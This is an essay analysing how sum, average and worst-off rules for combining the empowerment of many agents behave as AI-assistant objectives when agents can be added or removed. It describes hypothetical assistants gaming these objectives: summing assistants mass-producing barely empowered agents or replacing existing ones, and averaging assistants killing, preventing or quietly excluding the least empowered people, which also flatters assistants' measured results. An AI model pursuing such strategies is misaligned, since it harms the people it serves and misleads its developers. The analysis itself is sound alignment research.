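# Total, average and worst-off aggregation of empowerment, and how each rule responds to new agents

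## Empowerment, three ways of aggregating it, and what a new agent changes

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages, and is measured in bits. Several researchers have proposed it as a goal for AI assistants. An assistant with this goal acts to maintain or increase a person's influence over the future, without having to work out exactly what that person wants. An assistant helping one person needs only a way to measure that person's empowerment, but an assistant helping several people also needs a rule for combining their scores into one, because the same act can open options for one person and close them for another.

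The simplest rules add the numbers up, average them, or take only the smallest. Economists and philosophers have long compared these rules for wellbeing rather than empowerment. The choice between adding and averaging starts to matter when the number of people can change, which is the pa​rt of that work called population ethics. The AI literature has mostly left the question open. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an AI objective around the combined power of many humans, and remark near the end that "issues with population ethics" might arise in very large contexts.

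### Empowerment in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, treat an agent and its surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by choosing a sequence of n actions, and receives it through its own sensor n steps later. Mutual information, written I(A; S), is the number of bits that the sensor reading S carries on average about the actions A. That number depends on how the agent happens to act, so Klyubin and his co-authors take the largest value that any way of acting could produce:

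E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions on the action sequences A.

Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. It measures what an agent could do, so a person who could leave the house but stays in loses no empowerment.

When each action's result is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories the agent can bring about (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). If only the end result matters, k reliably reachable outcomes give log2 k bits. An agent whose actions change nothing has one outcome and 0 bits, a reliable light switch gives two outcomes and 1 bit, and a choice among 1,024 reliable outcomes gives 10 bits. Noise lowers empowerment, so a switch that leaves the light in the wrong position 11% of the time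 gives only about half a bit (own calculation).

Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the number of outcomes adds one bit. Ten people with a light switch each therefore have ten bits in total, the same as one person with 1,024 outcomes. The totals match because ten independent switches have 1,024 joint settings.

The modeller chooses what counts as a distinct outcome. Klyubin and colleagues count only differences that the agent can perceive. Turning a page with the left hand or the right counts as one outcome if the agent senses only which page is open, and as two if it also feels its hands move. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) instead starts from the future state of the world and uses a sensor to pick out the parts that matter to the agent.

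Empowerment does not depend on whether an agent's influence is useful to it. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an animal that can make a flash of light in a dark place gains empowerment from the flash, whether or not it does the animal any good. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that an assistant that maximizes empowerment can choose an interface with wide influence over things nobody cares about, and pass over one that would let the person attain every goal they might hold. This is a serious objection to the measure, but it concerns the numbers being aggregated and does not settle which aggregation rule to use.

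### Why give it to an assistant

An assistant that serves a person's goals has to infer them first, and it can infer them wrongly. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of empowerment as a way to avoid this step, because an assistant that widens the range of states a person can reach should help with most goals, including ones the person has not formed yet. The paper compares two agents in locked rooms, where only one agent has a key. That agent has more empowerment even if it never opens the door.

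Heitzig and Potham sketch how the idea developed. Salge and Polani (2017) discussed it in depth for a single human. Because capacity is hard to compute, Du and colleagues (2020) instead used the variance of the final states that a random policy reaches, and Myers and colleagues (2024) approximated capacity with learned representations of states. Most of this work pairs one assistant with one person, so it doesn't need an aggregation rule. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) covers the many-person case, with a different measure of power and a rule that gives extra weight to the least powerful. The sum, the average and the minimum are simpler rules, and their behaviour is easier to derive.

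### The three rules

Suppose an assistant counts n agents, whose empowerments are e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. The rules value the situation as follows:

- Sum rule: S = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ
- Average rule: m = S / n
- Worst-off rule: w = the smallest of e₁, …, eₙ

*Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) gives the counterparts of these rules for wellbeing, which are classical utilitarianism (the total view), average utilitarianism and maximin. In an empty population, the total is zero but the average and the minimum are undefined, so an assistant that could bring about an empty population would need a further convention for those two rules.

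As long as n stays the same, the sum and the average rank every pair of options identically, because the average is the sum divided by n, and dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change their order. This also holds for gambles, provided that n is the same in every possible result. The worst-off rule can rank options differently even when n is fixed. If one option gives three agents 10, 10 and 1 bits and another gives them 5 bits each, the sum (21 against 15) and the average (7 against 5) both put the first option ahead, but the minimum (1 against 5) puts the second ahead (own calculation). A developer who tests an assistant in a household of fixed size therefore cannot tell from its ranking of options whether it adds or averages.

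### When an agent joins

Suppose a new agent arrives with e bits of empowerment and changes the others' total by D. D is negative if the newcomer blocks a corridor that the others use, and positive if it unlocks doors for them. Yang and colleagues observed losses to third parties in gridworlds, where an assistant that learned to empower one user often reduced a bystander's empowerment.

The new sum is S + D + e, which exceeds S exactly when

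e + D > 0.

The new average is (S + D + e) / (n + 1). It exceeds S / n when n(S + D + e) > (n + 1)S. Cancelling nS on both sides leaves n(D + e) > S, which is to say

e + D > m,

where m is the mean before the arrival. The average changes by (e + D − m) / (n + 1), so the same newcomer moves it less in a large population than in a small one.

The minimum behaves differently because it depends on who gains and who loses, not just on the total D. It rises only if every agent at the old minimum w moves above it, nobody else drops to w or below, and the newcomer is also above w. An arrival that leaves the other agents unchanged therefore cannot raise the minimum.

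The table applies the conditions to four agents with 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits of empowerment. Their sum is 20 bits, their average is 5 and their minimum is 2 (own calculation).

| Newcomer | Effect on the others | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | none (D = 0) | 23, up | 4.6, down | 2, same |
| 3 bits | 8-bit agent falls to 4 (D = −4) | 19, down | 3.8, down | 2, same |
| 3 bits | 2-bit agent rises to 5 (D = +3) | 26, up | 5.2, up | 3, up |
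| 1 bit | 2-bit agent rises to 8 (D = +6) | 27, up | 5.4, up | 1, down |

A new agent raises the sum but lowers the average whenever e + D lies between zero and the mean, as in the top row. This range is as wide as the mean, so more newcomers fall within it when the existing population is more empowered. In the bottom row, the agent who was worst off gains six bits, but the minimum still falls because the newcomer has less empowerment than that agent had before the gain.

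### When an agent leaves

Now let an agent with r bits leave a population of at least two, and let D stand for the change in the total of those who remain. The sum becomes S − r + D, so it rises only if D > r: the others must gain more than the departed agent had. The average becomes (S − r + D) / (n − 1), and the same algebra as before shows that it rises when

r < m + D.

If the others neither gain nor lose empowerment, the average rises when an agent below the mean leaves. The minimum rises only if everyone who remains ends up above the old minimum, w. Without side effects, this happens only when the agent who leaves was the only one at w.

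If the 2-bit agent is removed from the example and the others stay the same, the sum falls from 20 to 18, the average rises from 5 to 6 and the minimum rises from 2 to 4 (own calculation). *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 2001) avoids the same problem in average utilitarianism by applying the principle to whole lifetimes, so that killing someone shortens a life without changing how many people ever live. The standard definition of empowerment scores an agent at a moment, so it lacks this protection.

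### The neutral level

The neutral level summarizes much of this in one number. It is the empowerment a new agent must have for its addition to leave the value of the situation unchanged, assuming no one else is affected. Blackorby and colleagues call its counterpart for wellbeing the critical level.

Setting D = 0 in the conditions above gives the neutral level for each rule. For the sum, it is zero for any population. Capacity cannot be negative, so an extra agent with no side effects never lowers the sum, and raises it if the agent has any control. (This allows the repugnant conclusion, in which enough barely empowered agents outweigh any number of highly empowered ones.) For the average, the neutral level is the current mean, which can change whenever somebody joins or leaves. The worst-off rule has no single neutral level, because any newcomer at or above the current minimum leaves the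 value unchanged, while any newcomer below it lowers the value. Blackorby and colleagues derive the uniqueness of the critical level from the strong Pareto principle, which says that a gain for one person is always an improvement if nobody else loses. The worst-off rule violates that principle because gains to anyone but the worst-off leave its value unchanged.

Under the average rule, the neutral level moves with the counted population (the set of agents whose empowerment enters the calculation), so the assistant's answer can depend on agents who have nothing to do with the choice. In the example with a mean of 5, a harmless 3-bit newcomer lowers the average. If the assistant also counts ten powerless agents on the far side of the world, whom the decision cannot affect, the mean falls to 20/14, or about 1.4 bits, and the same newcomer raises it (own calculation). The sum rule gives the same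 answer in both cases.

### What the rules assume about the scale

All of these calculations assume that one person's bits mean the same as another's. How strong that assumption must be depends on the rule, and a good way to find out is to change how people are scored and check whether the ranking of options stays the same.

With a fixed population, the sum and the average require only a common unit. Adding a different constant to each person's score doesn't change how either rule ranks two options, because the same people appear in both and the constants cancel. The worst-off rule requires comparable levels, so that "Ana has less than Ben" is meaningful, but it doesn't require a unit.

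When the population can change, the constants added to each agent's score no longer cancel. In *Information Invariance in Variable-Population Social-Choice Problems*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) show that ranking outcomes across different populations requires stronger assumptions than ranking them within one, and that impossibility results follow without them. Their handbook chapter of the same year adds that any such ranking needs comparable levels if it is to treat people impartially and count a gain for everyone as an improvement. A common unit is therefore not enough, even for the average. If two agents have 4 bits each, a third with 3 bits lowers the mean from 4 to 3.67. If 2 is added to the third agent's score alone, its arrival instead raises the mean to 4.33 (own calculation).

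Adding the same number to every agent's score leaves the ranking by average unchanged, because every mean rises by that number. It can change the ranking by sum when populations differ in size. Two agents with 4 bits each have a higher total than three agents with 2 bits each, 8 to 6, but if every score rises by 3 bits, the three agents have the higher total, 15 to 14 (own calculation). The sum therefore needs a common unit and a meaningful zero, while the average needs a common unit and a common starting point, which can be set anywhere. Blackorby and colleagues report that requiring rankings to stay the same under every common shift and rescaling of the scores leads, together with some further axioms, to average utilitarianism.

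Ranking groups by their minimum empowerment gives the same result under any re-scoring that keeps the order of the levels and treats everyone alike. Rankings by sum or average can change. For example, two agents with 10 and 0 bits have a lower sum than two agents with 6 bits each (10 against 12), but a higher sum if we count outcomes instead of bits (1,025 against 128). The average reverses in the same way, while the minimum is higher for the equal pair on both scales (own calculation). Anyone who adds or averages bits is therefore taking a position on how much extra options are worth to an agent that already has many.

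Bits have a common unit and a natural zero, so they formally meet every one of these demands, but their zero may not be the right one. In the total view, zero marks a life on the border of being worth living. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997) point out in *Price-Independent Welfare Prescriptions and Population Size* that adding up utilities amounts to classical utilitarianism only when zero has that meaning. If the border is above zero, adding people whose lives fall between zero and the border raises the total. Zero bits marks powerlessness, which is a property of a channel. Someone who thinks that a person who controls only a light switch is in a terrible position has no reason to accept zero as the neutral level.

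Empowerment levels are also less reliable than they look, because capacity depends on the time horizon and on what the model records. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as relative to a horizon and a convention about resolution. Consider a person who can set one reliable switch at each of ten steps. If only the final position counts, that person has 1 bit. If the whole sequence of positions counts, there are 1,024 distinguishable histories, or 10 bits (own calculation). An assistant whose world model is detailed for one person and coarse for another may therefore misidentify which of them is worst-off, even if its arithmetic is correct.

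Blackorby and colleagues propose fixing two points on each person's wellbeing scale, with a neutral life at 0 and an excellent life at 1. Scores that were comparable only within one person's life then become fully comparable between people, so any of the rules can use them. The same method would work for empowerment if we could specify how many bits are neutral and how many are excellent for each agent, but the definition of channel capacity doesn't determine either number.

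## Summing: an assistant that can create many weakly empowered agents

If ten people each have 20 bits of empowerment, each can reliably bring about any one of 1,048,576 outcomes, and their sum is 200 bits. A population of 201 agents who each control only one reliable light switch has 201 bits, so it ranks higher under the sum rule. It ranks far lower under the average and the minimum, which are both 1 bit for the agents and 20 bits for the ten people (own calculation).

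The agents can be much weaker than this. Suppose that each agent's switch leaves the light in the wrong position 40% of the time. The capacity of such a switch is

1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.029 bits,

so about 6,900 of these agents also have more than 200 bits in total (own calculation). In general, if N people have E bits each and the weak agents have ε bits each, the weak agents have the higher sum once there are more than NE/ε of them. That number is finite for any ε above zero.

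If an assistant can add the 201 agents without taking anything from the ten people, it has no reason to choose between the two groups, because keeping both gives a total of 401 bits. The groups compete only when they need the same space, energy or hardware.

### Dividing a fixed stock of options

In a hypothetical example, an assistant divides 3,000 buttons, each with a different effect, equally among n agents. It can make n as large as it likes. Each agent may press one of its own buttons, so it has 3,000/n options and log₂(3,000/n) bits of empowerment (own calculation).

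| Agents | Options each | Bits each | Sum in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 11.55 | 11.55 |
| 10 | 300 | 8.23 | 82.3 |
| 100 | 30 | 4.91 | 491 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1.58 | 1,585 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the shares are equal, the average and the minimum both equal the figure in the third column. Both are highest with a single agent, while the sum is highest with many. If M options are divided equally among n agents, the total is n log₂(M/n), and its slope as n grows is log₂(M/n) − log₂ e, where e ≈ 2.72 is the base of natural logarithms. The slope is zero, and the total is highest, when each agent has e options. With 3,000 options, that means roughly 1,100 agents with 1.44 bits each. If options come only in whole numbers, the total is highest with 1,000 agents that have three options each.

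The slope also shows why the assistant stops there. One more agent adds log₂(M/n) bits of its own, but it takes buttons from the others, which lowers their combined empowerment by about 1.44 bits. Creating agents therefore raises the total until a new agent would get no more than about 1.44 bits.

The best share does not depend on M. With three million buttons, the assistant would create about 1.1 million agents, and each would still have 1.44 bits of empowerment (own calculation). The assistant would use a thousandfold increase in resources only to create more agents, without giving any of them more control.

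This result depends on each new agent bringing an extra press. A thousand agents with three buttons and one press each can jointly produce 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of effects, while one agent with all 3,000 buttons and a single press can produce 3,000 effects. If the scarce resource is instead switches, and each agent can set all the switches it owns, dividing them among more agents doesn't raise the total. Twenty switches give 20 bits in total whether one agent has them all or twenty agents have one each. The sum rule then gives both arrangements the same score, so any drawback to creating agents makes a single agent the better choice.

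The extra press doesn't have to come from a new agent either, since one person who could press a button in each of a thousand banks of three would also have 1,585 bits. The sum rule favours new agents when creating them is the easiest way to add independent choices. A person has limited time and attention, so at some point creating new agents probably is the easiest way.

### Bits and option counts

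Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so one more option for someone who already has 1,048,576 adds only about 1.4 millionths of a bit. Twenty agents with one switch each have the same total empowerment as that person (own calculations).

There is a good reason to use the logarithm within one person's life. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives it, for a related measure of power, from axioms that include "composition additivity". This axiom says that if a person acts in two situations that don't affect each other, and each of their goals combines a goal in one with a goal in the other, then their overall power should be the sum of their power in the two. For example, someone who can choose among eight outfits (3 bits) and four lunches (2 bits) has 32 combinations, or 5 bits. The axiom only covers separate parts of one person's life, so adding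 across separate people, as the sum rule does, needs a further argument.

If the assistant instead adds up numbers of options, one agent with 1,048,576 options equals 524,288 agents with one switch each, rather than twenty. But an agent whose actions change nothing still has one outcome and so counts for one option, which means that a little over a million powerless agents would have a higher total than the agent with 1,048,576 options. Counting only the options beyond the first fixes this, and that agent then equals 1,048,575 one-switch agents (own calculation).

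The change of scale also alters the button example. The sum of option counts is 3,000 however the assistant divides the options, so it doesn't favor any division. The sum of options beyond each agent's first is 3,000 − n for n agents, which is highest with one agent. More generally, when creating an agent uses up only the options it receives, the sum is highest when agents are the size that yields the most value per option. That size is tiny when value is measured in bits, and as large as possible when it is measured in options beyond the first. On either scale, enough weak agents will have the higher total if the supply of options is unlimited. Even counting only options beyond the first, 10,485,751 one-switch agents have a higher total than the original ten people (own calculation).

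Summing empowerment in bits therefore protects well against one enormously empowered agent but very little against many weakly empowered ones, while summing option counts is more exposed to the single agent. That agent would resemble the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains so much from resources that utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone else to it. To match ten people at 20 bits each, it would need 2²⁰⁰ options (about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰) when summing bits, but only about 10.5 million when summing option counts (own calculation).

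### Which agents are cheap to create

So far, a new agent has used no resources apart from the options it receives. If each one instead uses up ten buttons' worth of resources before it controls anything, the number of agents that maximises total empowerment falls from about 1,100 to about 160, with 3.1 bits each. At a hundred buttons' worth, it falls to 22, with 5.2 bits each (own calculation). A fixed resource requirement favours fewer, more empowered agents, so the danger of a huge, weak population is greatest where creating another agent takes almost no resources.

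Copying software is much cheaper than raising a human, which takes years and a great deal of money. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider machine minds that have experiences, desires and the capacity to reason. Given enough hardware, such minds could multiply exponentially until something else ran short. They also expect these minds to need much less to live on. In one illustration, the energy that sustains a human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year. One person's energy would therefore support 120 minds at a time. If each controls only a light switch, which gives it one bit of empowerment, their sum is 120 bits, six times that of a person with 20 bits (own calculation).

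They add that digital minds might think thousands of times faster than people. This matters for empowerment only if the measure counts whole histories of actions. In that case, a program that can reset its switch a thousand times while a person resets theirs once has 1,000 bits of empowerment, and the person has 1 (own calculation).

Shulman and Bostrom ask what size of mind produces the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources. If wellbeing grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, the best choice is "vast numbers of tiny minds", down to the scale of insects or even thermostats. If it grows faster, a few giant minds are better. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. In the button example, many small agents are better, because bits grow more slowly than options once an agent has more than e options.

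Very simple systems are more likely to have empowerment than wellbeing. It is very doubtful that a thermostat has any welfare, but a controller that can turn a heater on or off and sense the result has a channel with positive capacity, and the definition of empowerment doesn't require it to feel or want anything. *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (2023) discusses a related problem for utilitarians, who might have to prefer a large population of small animals to a small population of large ones if the small animals have more welfare in total. The paper raises the same question about AI systems. A utilitarian can reply that microbes and thermostats probably feel nothing, but an assistant that sums empowerment would still count them unless its designers excluded them from the population.

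The online commentary *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes Shulman and Bostrom for conflating individuals who benefit unusually well from resources with groups that outweigh humans because they are numerous. The criticism is fair, and the distinction matters here because no individual controller has a strong claim under the sum rule. A safeguard designed to detect unusually powerful agents would therefore miss many weak agents that together outweigh humans.

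#### Whether a copy counts as another agent

Summing empowerment across agents requires knowing how many agents there are. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that counting them is hard for AI, because the same hardware and software can serve many roles at once. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the original.

For the sum rule the answer often makes no difference. Two copies with an independent switch each have 2 bits, and so does one agent with two switches. The average changes, from 1 bit to 2, when the modeller treats the copies as one agent (own calculation). Copies may not be independent, however. If two copies receive the same inputs and always make the same choice, they can produce only two joint settings, not four. Scored separately they still have 1 bit each, so the sum credits them with 2 bits when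 they have 1 between them. (Overlapping control causes the same kind of double counting.)

Shulman and Bostrom compare unlimited copying to an election in which people could clone themselves and the clones could vote. One remedy they mention is to make the creator share their voting power with the copies. The same remedy would work for empowerment. If n copies share one agent's weight, each counts for 1/n, and together they contribute their average. Turning an agent with 20 bits of empowerment into a thousand copies with one switch each would then lower its contribution from 20 bits to 1 (own calculation). But a designer could avoid the restriction by making each new agent slightly different, so the rule needs a measure of similarity.

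*Eigenism* (2026) proposes a more general discount that applies to wellbeing and depends on how much a newcomer adds to the history and relationships of an existing community. When M barely happy strangers join N people, their contribution depends on the fraction M/(N + M), which approaches 1 as M grows, so their total value has an upper limit. This would stop a crowd of near-identical agents from outweighing everyone else. But any stranger with no ties to the community would also count for less, even if that stranger were a person.

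#### Replacement and compromise

Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to produce rapid turnover, with developers erasing obsolete minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. Under the sum rule, existing agents have no special protection, and replacing them is an improvement whenever the new agents have more bits in total. If the hardware that runs one agent with 20 bits can instead run 21 agents with one bit each, from control of a single switch, the replacement raises the total from 20 bits to 21.

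A compromise may reduce the sum very little. Shulman and Bostrom suggest giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds and 0.01% to humans, which is almost as good by total utilitarian standards as giving everything to digital minds. If the economy grows enough, the human share could also satisfy most of what humans want. In the button example, the highest achievable sum is proportional to the number of buttons, so reserving 0.01% of them for existing people reduces the sum by about 0.01%. A person with a ten-thousandth of the options has 13.3 fewer bits than a person with all of them (own calculation), which is a large loss but leaves plenty of control if the total is large enough. But an assistant that maximizes the sum would still take the last 0.01%, so the designers would have to impose the reserve as a constraint.

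### The repugnant conclusion and mere addition

The crowd of light-switch owners is a version of what Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The conclusion is that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* recounts that Henry Sidgwick had already come close to this problem when he argued that utilitarians should encourage population growth until total happiness, not average happiness, is greatest.

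The total view implies this directly, by the same arithmetic as NE/ε above. Parfit also reached it without assuming that value is a sum, in what he called the mere addition paradox:

1. Start with population A, in which everyone has an excellent life.
2. Add a separate group whose lives are worse but still worth living, and leave the original people unaffected. It is hard to see how the result, A+, could be worse than A.
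3. Make everyone in A+ equally well off, at a level above the average in A+. The result, B, has the same number of people as A+ and seems better.
4. If B is better than A+, and A+ is not worse than A, it seems to follow that B is not worse than A, although its people are less well off than those in A.
5. Repeat the steps from B until the lives are barely worth living.

One could object that A+ is neither better than A, nor worse, nor exactly as good, so step 4 doesn't follow. Huemer (2008) answers this objection in *In Defence of Repugnance* by making the original people slightly better off in A+. He calls this benign addition and gives these worlds as an example. The last three columns follow from his numbers.

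| World | People and welfare | Total | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 1 million at 101, 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 | 3 |

Huemer's argument has three premises. First, adding people with worthwhile lives while benefiting everyone else makes the world better, so A+ is better than A. Second, among worlds with the same people, one with a higher total, a higher average and more equality is better, so Z is better than A+. Third, "better than" is transitive, so Z is better than A. Maximin and average utilitarianism both agree that Z is better than A+ but deny that A+ is better than A.

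The same steps work in bits. Let A be the ten people with 20 bits each. In A+ they have 21 bits each and 290 new agents have one switch (1 bit) each, for a total of 500 bits. In Z all 300 agents have 2 bits each, which raises the total to 600 and the average from 1.67 to 2. But the second step, from A+ to Z, depends on the scale. The agents have about 21 million options in total in A+ and 1,200 in Z (own calculation). Measured in options, the step makes power more equal by removing nearly all of it, so Huemer's premise no longer applies. The argument can be rebuilt in options by adding more agents, but it takes far more than a few hundred.

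### Zero bits is not a neutral life

Zero bits of empowerment means that an agent is powerless, which is different from its life being barely worth living. A person who is completely paralysed, but free of pain and with people they love, may have nearly zero bits and a good life. A prisoner who can arrange the objects in a cell in a thousand ways has about 10 bits, but may wish never to have been born.

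The conclusion for empowerment is worse than Parfit's in one respect. Everyone in his enormous population has a life worth living, though barely, but the sum rule for empowerment doesn't require lives to be worth living at all. An agent in constant agony who controls one switch adds 1 bit, the same as a contented agent would. Under the total view, the agony would count as a loss.

If the new agents are thermostats, none of them suffers or benefits. The objection is then that creating them wastes resources people could have used, which is bad, but "repugnant" isn't quite the right word for it.

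The difference also removes the main support for benign addition. Huemer defends it with a principle he calls Modal Pareto: if every being who would exist in either of two worlds would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest, the first is better. The newcomers in his A+ would rather live at level 1 than not at all. We can't infer from an agent's 1 bit that it would rather exist, and a thermostat has no self-interest. Without that support, the step from A to A+ assumes that extra empowerment is good whichever agent has it. A designer could set a positive neutral level by subtracting a fixed number of bits from each agent. However, no number of bits separates lives worth living from the rest.

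### Whether the defences of the total view carry over

Many philosophers who know the repugnant conclusion well don't think it refutes the total view. *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers, who agree that an approach to population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they disagree about the reasons. So a developer can't dismiss the sum rule for empowerment merely by pointing to a crowd of light switches. It also matters whether the reasons for tolerating the original conclusion apply to empowerment.

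Huemer argues that our intuitions about very large populations are unreliable, partly because we can't picture large numbers. For example, a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if folded fifty times, but most people guess less than a hundred feet. Comparing twenty light switches with a million options involves the same kind of repeated doubling, so anyone doing it should be wary of their first reaction. Huemer also suspects that we imagine living in each world and prefer the one that would be nicer for us, which could easily affect how we judge empowerment.

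Another of his explanations is that we may mistake a life slightly above zero for one slightly below it. This doesn't apply to empowerment, because we can calculate the capacity of a faulty switch to as many decimal places as we like, and we don't place a low value on it because we misjudge the number.

Besides weakening the intuition, Huemer offers several arguments for the opposite view. His equivalence argument starts from the claim that enjoying two benefits one after the other is as good as enjoying them together. It adds that a benefit is worth as much if it goes to a second person, even one who would not otherwise exist. It follows that a larger population can make up for a proportionally lower average.

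Bits satisfy a version of the first claim exactly, because two switches set once give four results and one switch set twice gives four histories. The argument fails for empowerment at the second claim. Suppose a lock opens only when twenty switches are in the right positions. One person who has all twenty switches and knows the code can open it. Twenty strangers with a switch each can produce the same 1,048,576 combinations between them, but none of them can choose the combination. Unlike Huemer's pleasures, options often lose value when they are spread across people, because they are useful when one person can combine them in a plan.

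Huemer also argues that good lives don't become less valuable as more people have them. He says money, conversation and trips to Paris have diminishing value because they are instrumental goods, worth having for what they lead to, and each extra unit leads to less. Welfare is good in itself, so this explanation doesn't apply to it. But proposals for empowering assistants mostly treat empowerment as a way to help people reach goals that the assistant can't identify, so on Huemer's account we should expect it to have diminishing returns. The logarithm gives diminishing returns within each agent. The sum has none across agents, which is reasonable if each newcomer has its own life in which to use its options. If newcomers have no goals, even their first bit of empowerment is worthless, because their options lead to nothing of value.

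One practical reason that Zuber and colleagues list is that the repugnant conclusion assumes populations of unlimited size, and the total view might never recommend anything repugnant among the choices people actually face. This is much less reassuring for an assistant that can copy software. In the button example, resources are strictly limited, and the sum rule still chooses the crowd of weakly empowered agents.

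They also report an argument that the alternatives are no better. When we add people to a large population that the choice doesn't affect, even average utilitarianism can rank many poor lives above a few excellent ones. The same can happen when we average bits of empowerment. Suppose a million powerless agents already exist. Adding ten people with 20 bits each raises the mean to 0.00019999… bits, while adding 201 one-switch agents with one bit each raises it to 0.00020096, so the average rule ranks the second option higher (own calculation). This supports the sum rule, or at least counts against thinking that dividing by n solves the problem.

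In a late paper, Parfit called his earlier reasoning about the Repugnant Conclusion a mistake, since strong arguments don't fail merely because their conclusions are implausible. Yet in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) also tried to defend a strong form of lexical superiority, on which no quantity of some lesser goods can outweigh certain greater ones. A designer could similarly say that no number of light switches outweighs one person's ability to leave a building, speak freely or refuse medical treatment.

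Huemer objects to such views because small steps lead from the best goods to lesser ones, so an unbridgeable gap at any one step looks arbitrary. The objection applies to a threshold in bits, since nothing special happens between 9 bits and 10. It applies less to a list of particular abilities, because being able to leave a building differs in kind from having one more switch. But the assistant would then have to know which abilities matter to people, and empowerment appealed to designers because it seemed to avoid that question.

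## Averaging: an assistant that can remove or exclude weakly empowered agents

Suppose an assistant averages over four agents with 10, 8, 3 and 1 bits of empowerment, for a mean of 5.5 bits. In each row of the table, the assistant removes the weakest remaining agent without changing the others' empowerment (own calculation).

| Agents left | Sum | Average | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8, 3, 1 | 22 | 5.5 | |
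| 10, 8, 3 | 21 | 7 | +1.5 |
| 10, 8 | 18 | 9 | +2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | +1 |

The average rule ranks each row above the one before it, and the sum rule ranks it below. Removing an agent with r bits from a group of n raises the mean by (m − r)/(n − 1), where m is the mean before the removal. The assistant can therefore keep raising the mean by removing agents below it, until all the remaining agents have the same empowerment. Even an agent that starts above the mean can later fall below it, as the 8-bit agent does once the two weaker agents have gone.

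The mean can rise even if every remaining agent loses empowerment. If removing the 1-bit agent leaves each of the other three with one bit less, they have 9, 7 and 2 bits, and the mean rises from 5.5 to 6 (own calculation).

Averages of wellbeing have the same problem when they cover only the people alive at a given time. Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, notes that on such a definition it would have been better if everyone but the best-off had "just dropped dead". Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, shows that this happens even when nobody is badly off. In his example, the happiest people today have 10 units of happiness a year, while almost everyone in an imagined population has 1,000 and one person has 900. A theory that averages happiness at each moment and then adds up the moments requires us to kill that person.

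Hurka's theory has the same form as a common AI objective. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, usually maximizes the total of its rewards over successive time steps. If the reward at each step is the current average empowerment, the assistant averages across people and then adds across time.

### Ending an agent, preventing it, or not counting it

The mean rises from 5.5 to 7 whether the assistant ends the 1-bit agent's existence, prevents it from coming into existence, or leaves it alone and stops counting it. These methods differ in who suffers and in how easily a developer would notice.

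Ending an agent's existence means killing a person or deleting a program. A developer can forbid particular acts of this kind, and others will usually notice the victim's absence.

Preventing a weakly empowered agent from coming into existence has no existing victim, and the assistant can often do it by doing nothing. If it manages a computer cluster, it can decline to start a program that would have little control. If it advises prospective parents, it can steer them away from having a child it predicts will have few options. This advice would most affect people who are poor or who expect to have a disabled child, even if the child would have a good life.

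Exclusion changes only which agents the assistant counts. The excluded agent still has its 1 bit, but the assistant now treats it as part of the surroundings, like a door, and has no reason to leave it even that bit. Moving the bit to the strongest agent leaves the mean of all four agents at 5.5, but raises the mean of the three the assistant still counts from 7 to 7.33 (own calculation).

The assistant gains nothing by excluding agents if it judges every future by its present list of agents. But if it judges each future by the list it will have at that time, it has an incentive to exclude weakly empowered agents, because this may be the easiest way to raise the average. Developers have a similar incentive, because an assistant that overlooks the least capable users will appear to achieve more for the average user.

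The sum rule gives some protection here, since leaving out the 1-bit agent lowers the total from 22 to 21. But the total falls only by the amount of the agent's empowerment, so the assistant can leave out a completely powerless agent without lowering it.

### Creating agents above the mean

An assistant can also raise the average by adding highly empowered agents. Suppose ten people have 10 bits each, and the assistant creates ten agents with 30 bits each. The total rises from 100 to 400 bits and the mean doubles from 10 to 20, though the original people gain nothing. Giving each of the ten people nine more bits instead would multiply each person's options by 512 but raise the mean only to 19, so the average rule would favour creating the new agents (own calculation).

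The mean could rise even if the new agents harmed the people. If the new agents took every option the ten people had, the total would be 300 bits among twenty agents, and the mean would rise from 10 to 15 bits. Removing the ten powerless people would then raise the mean to 30 bits (own calculation).

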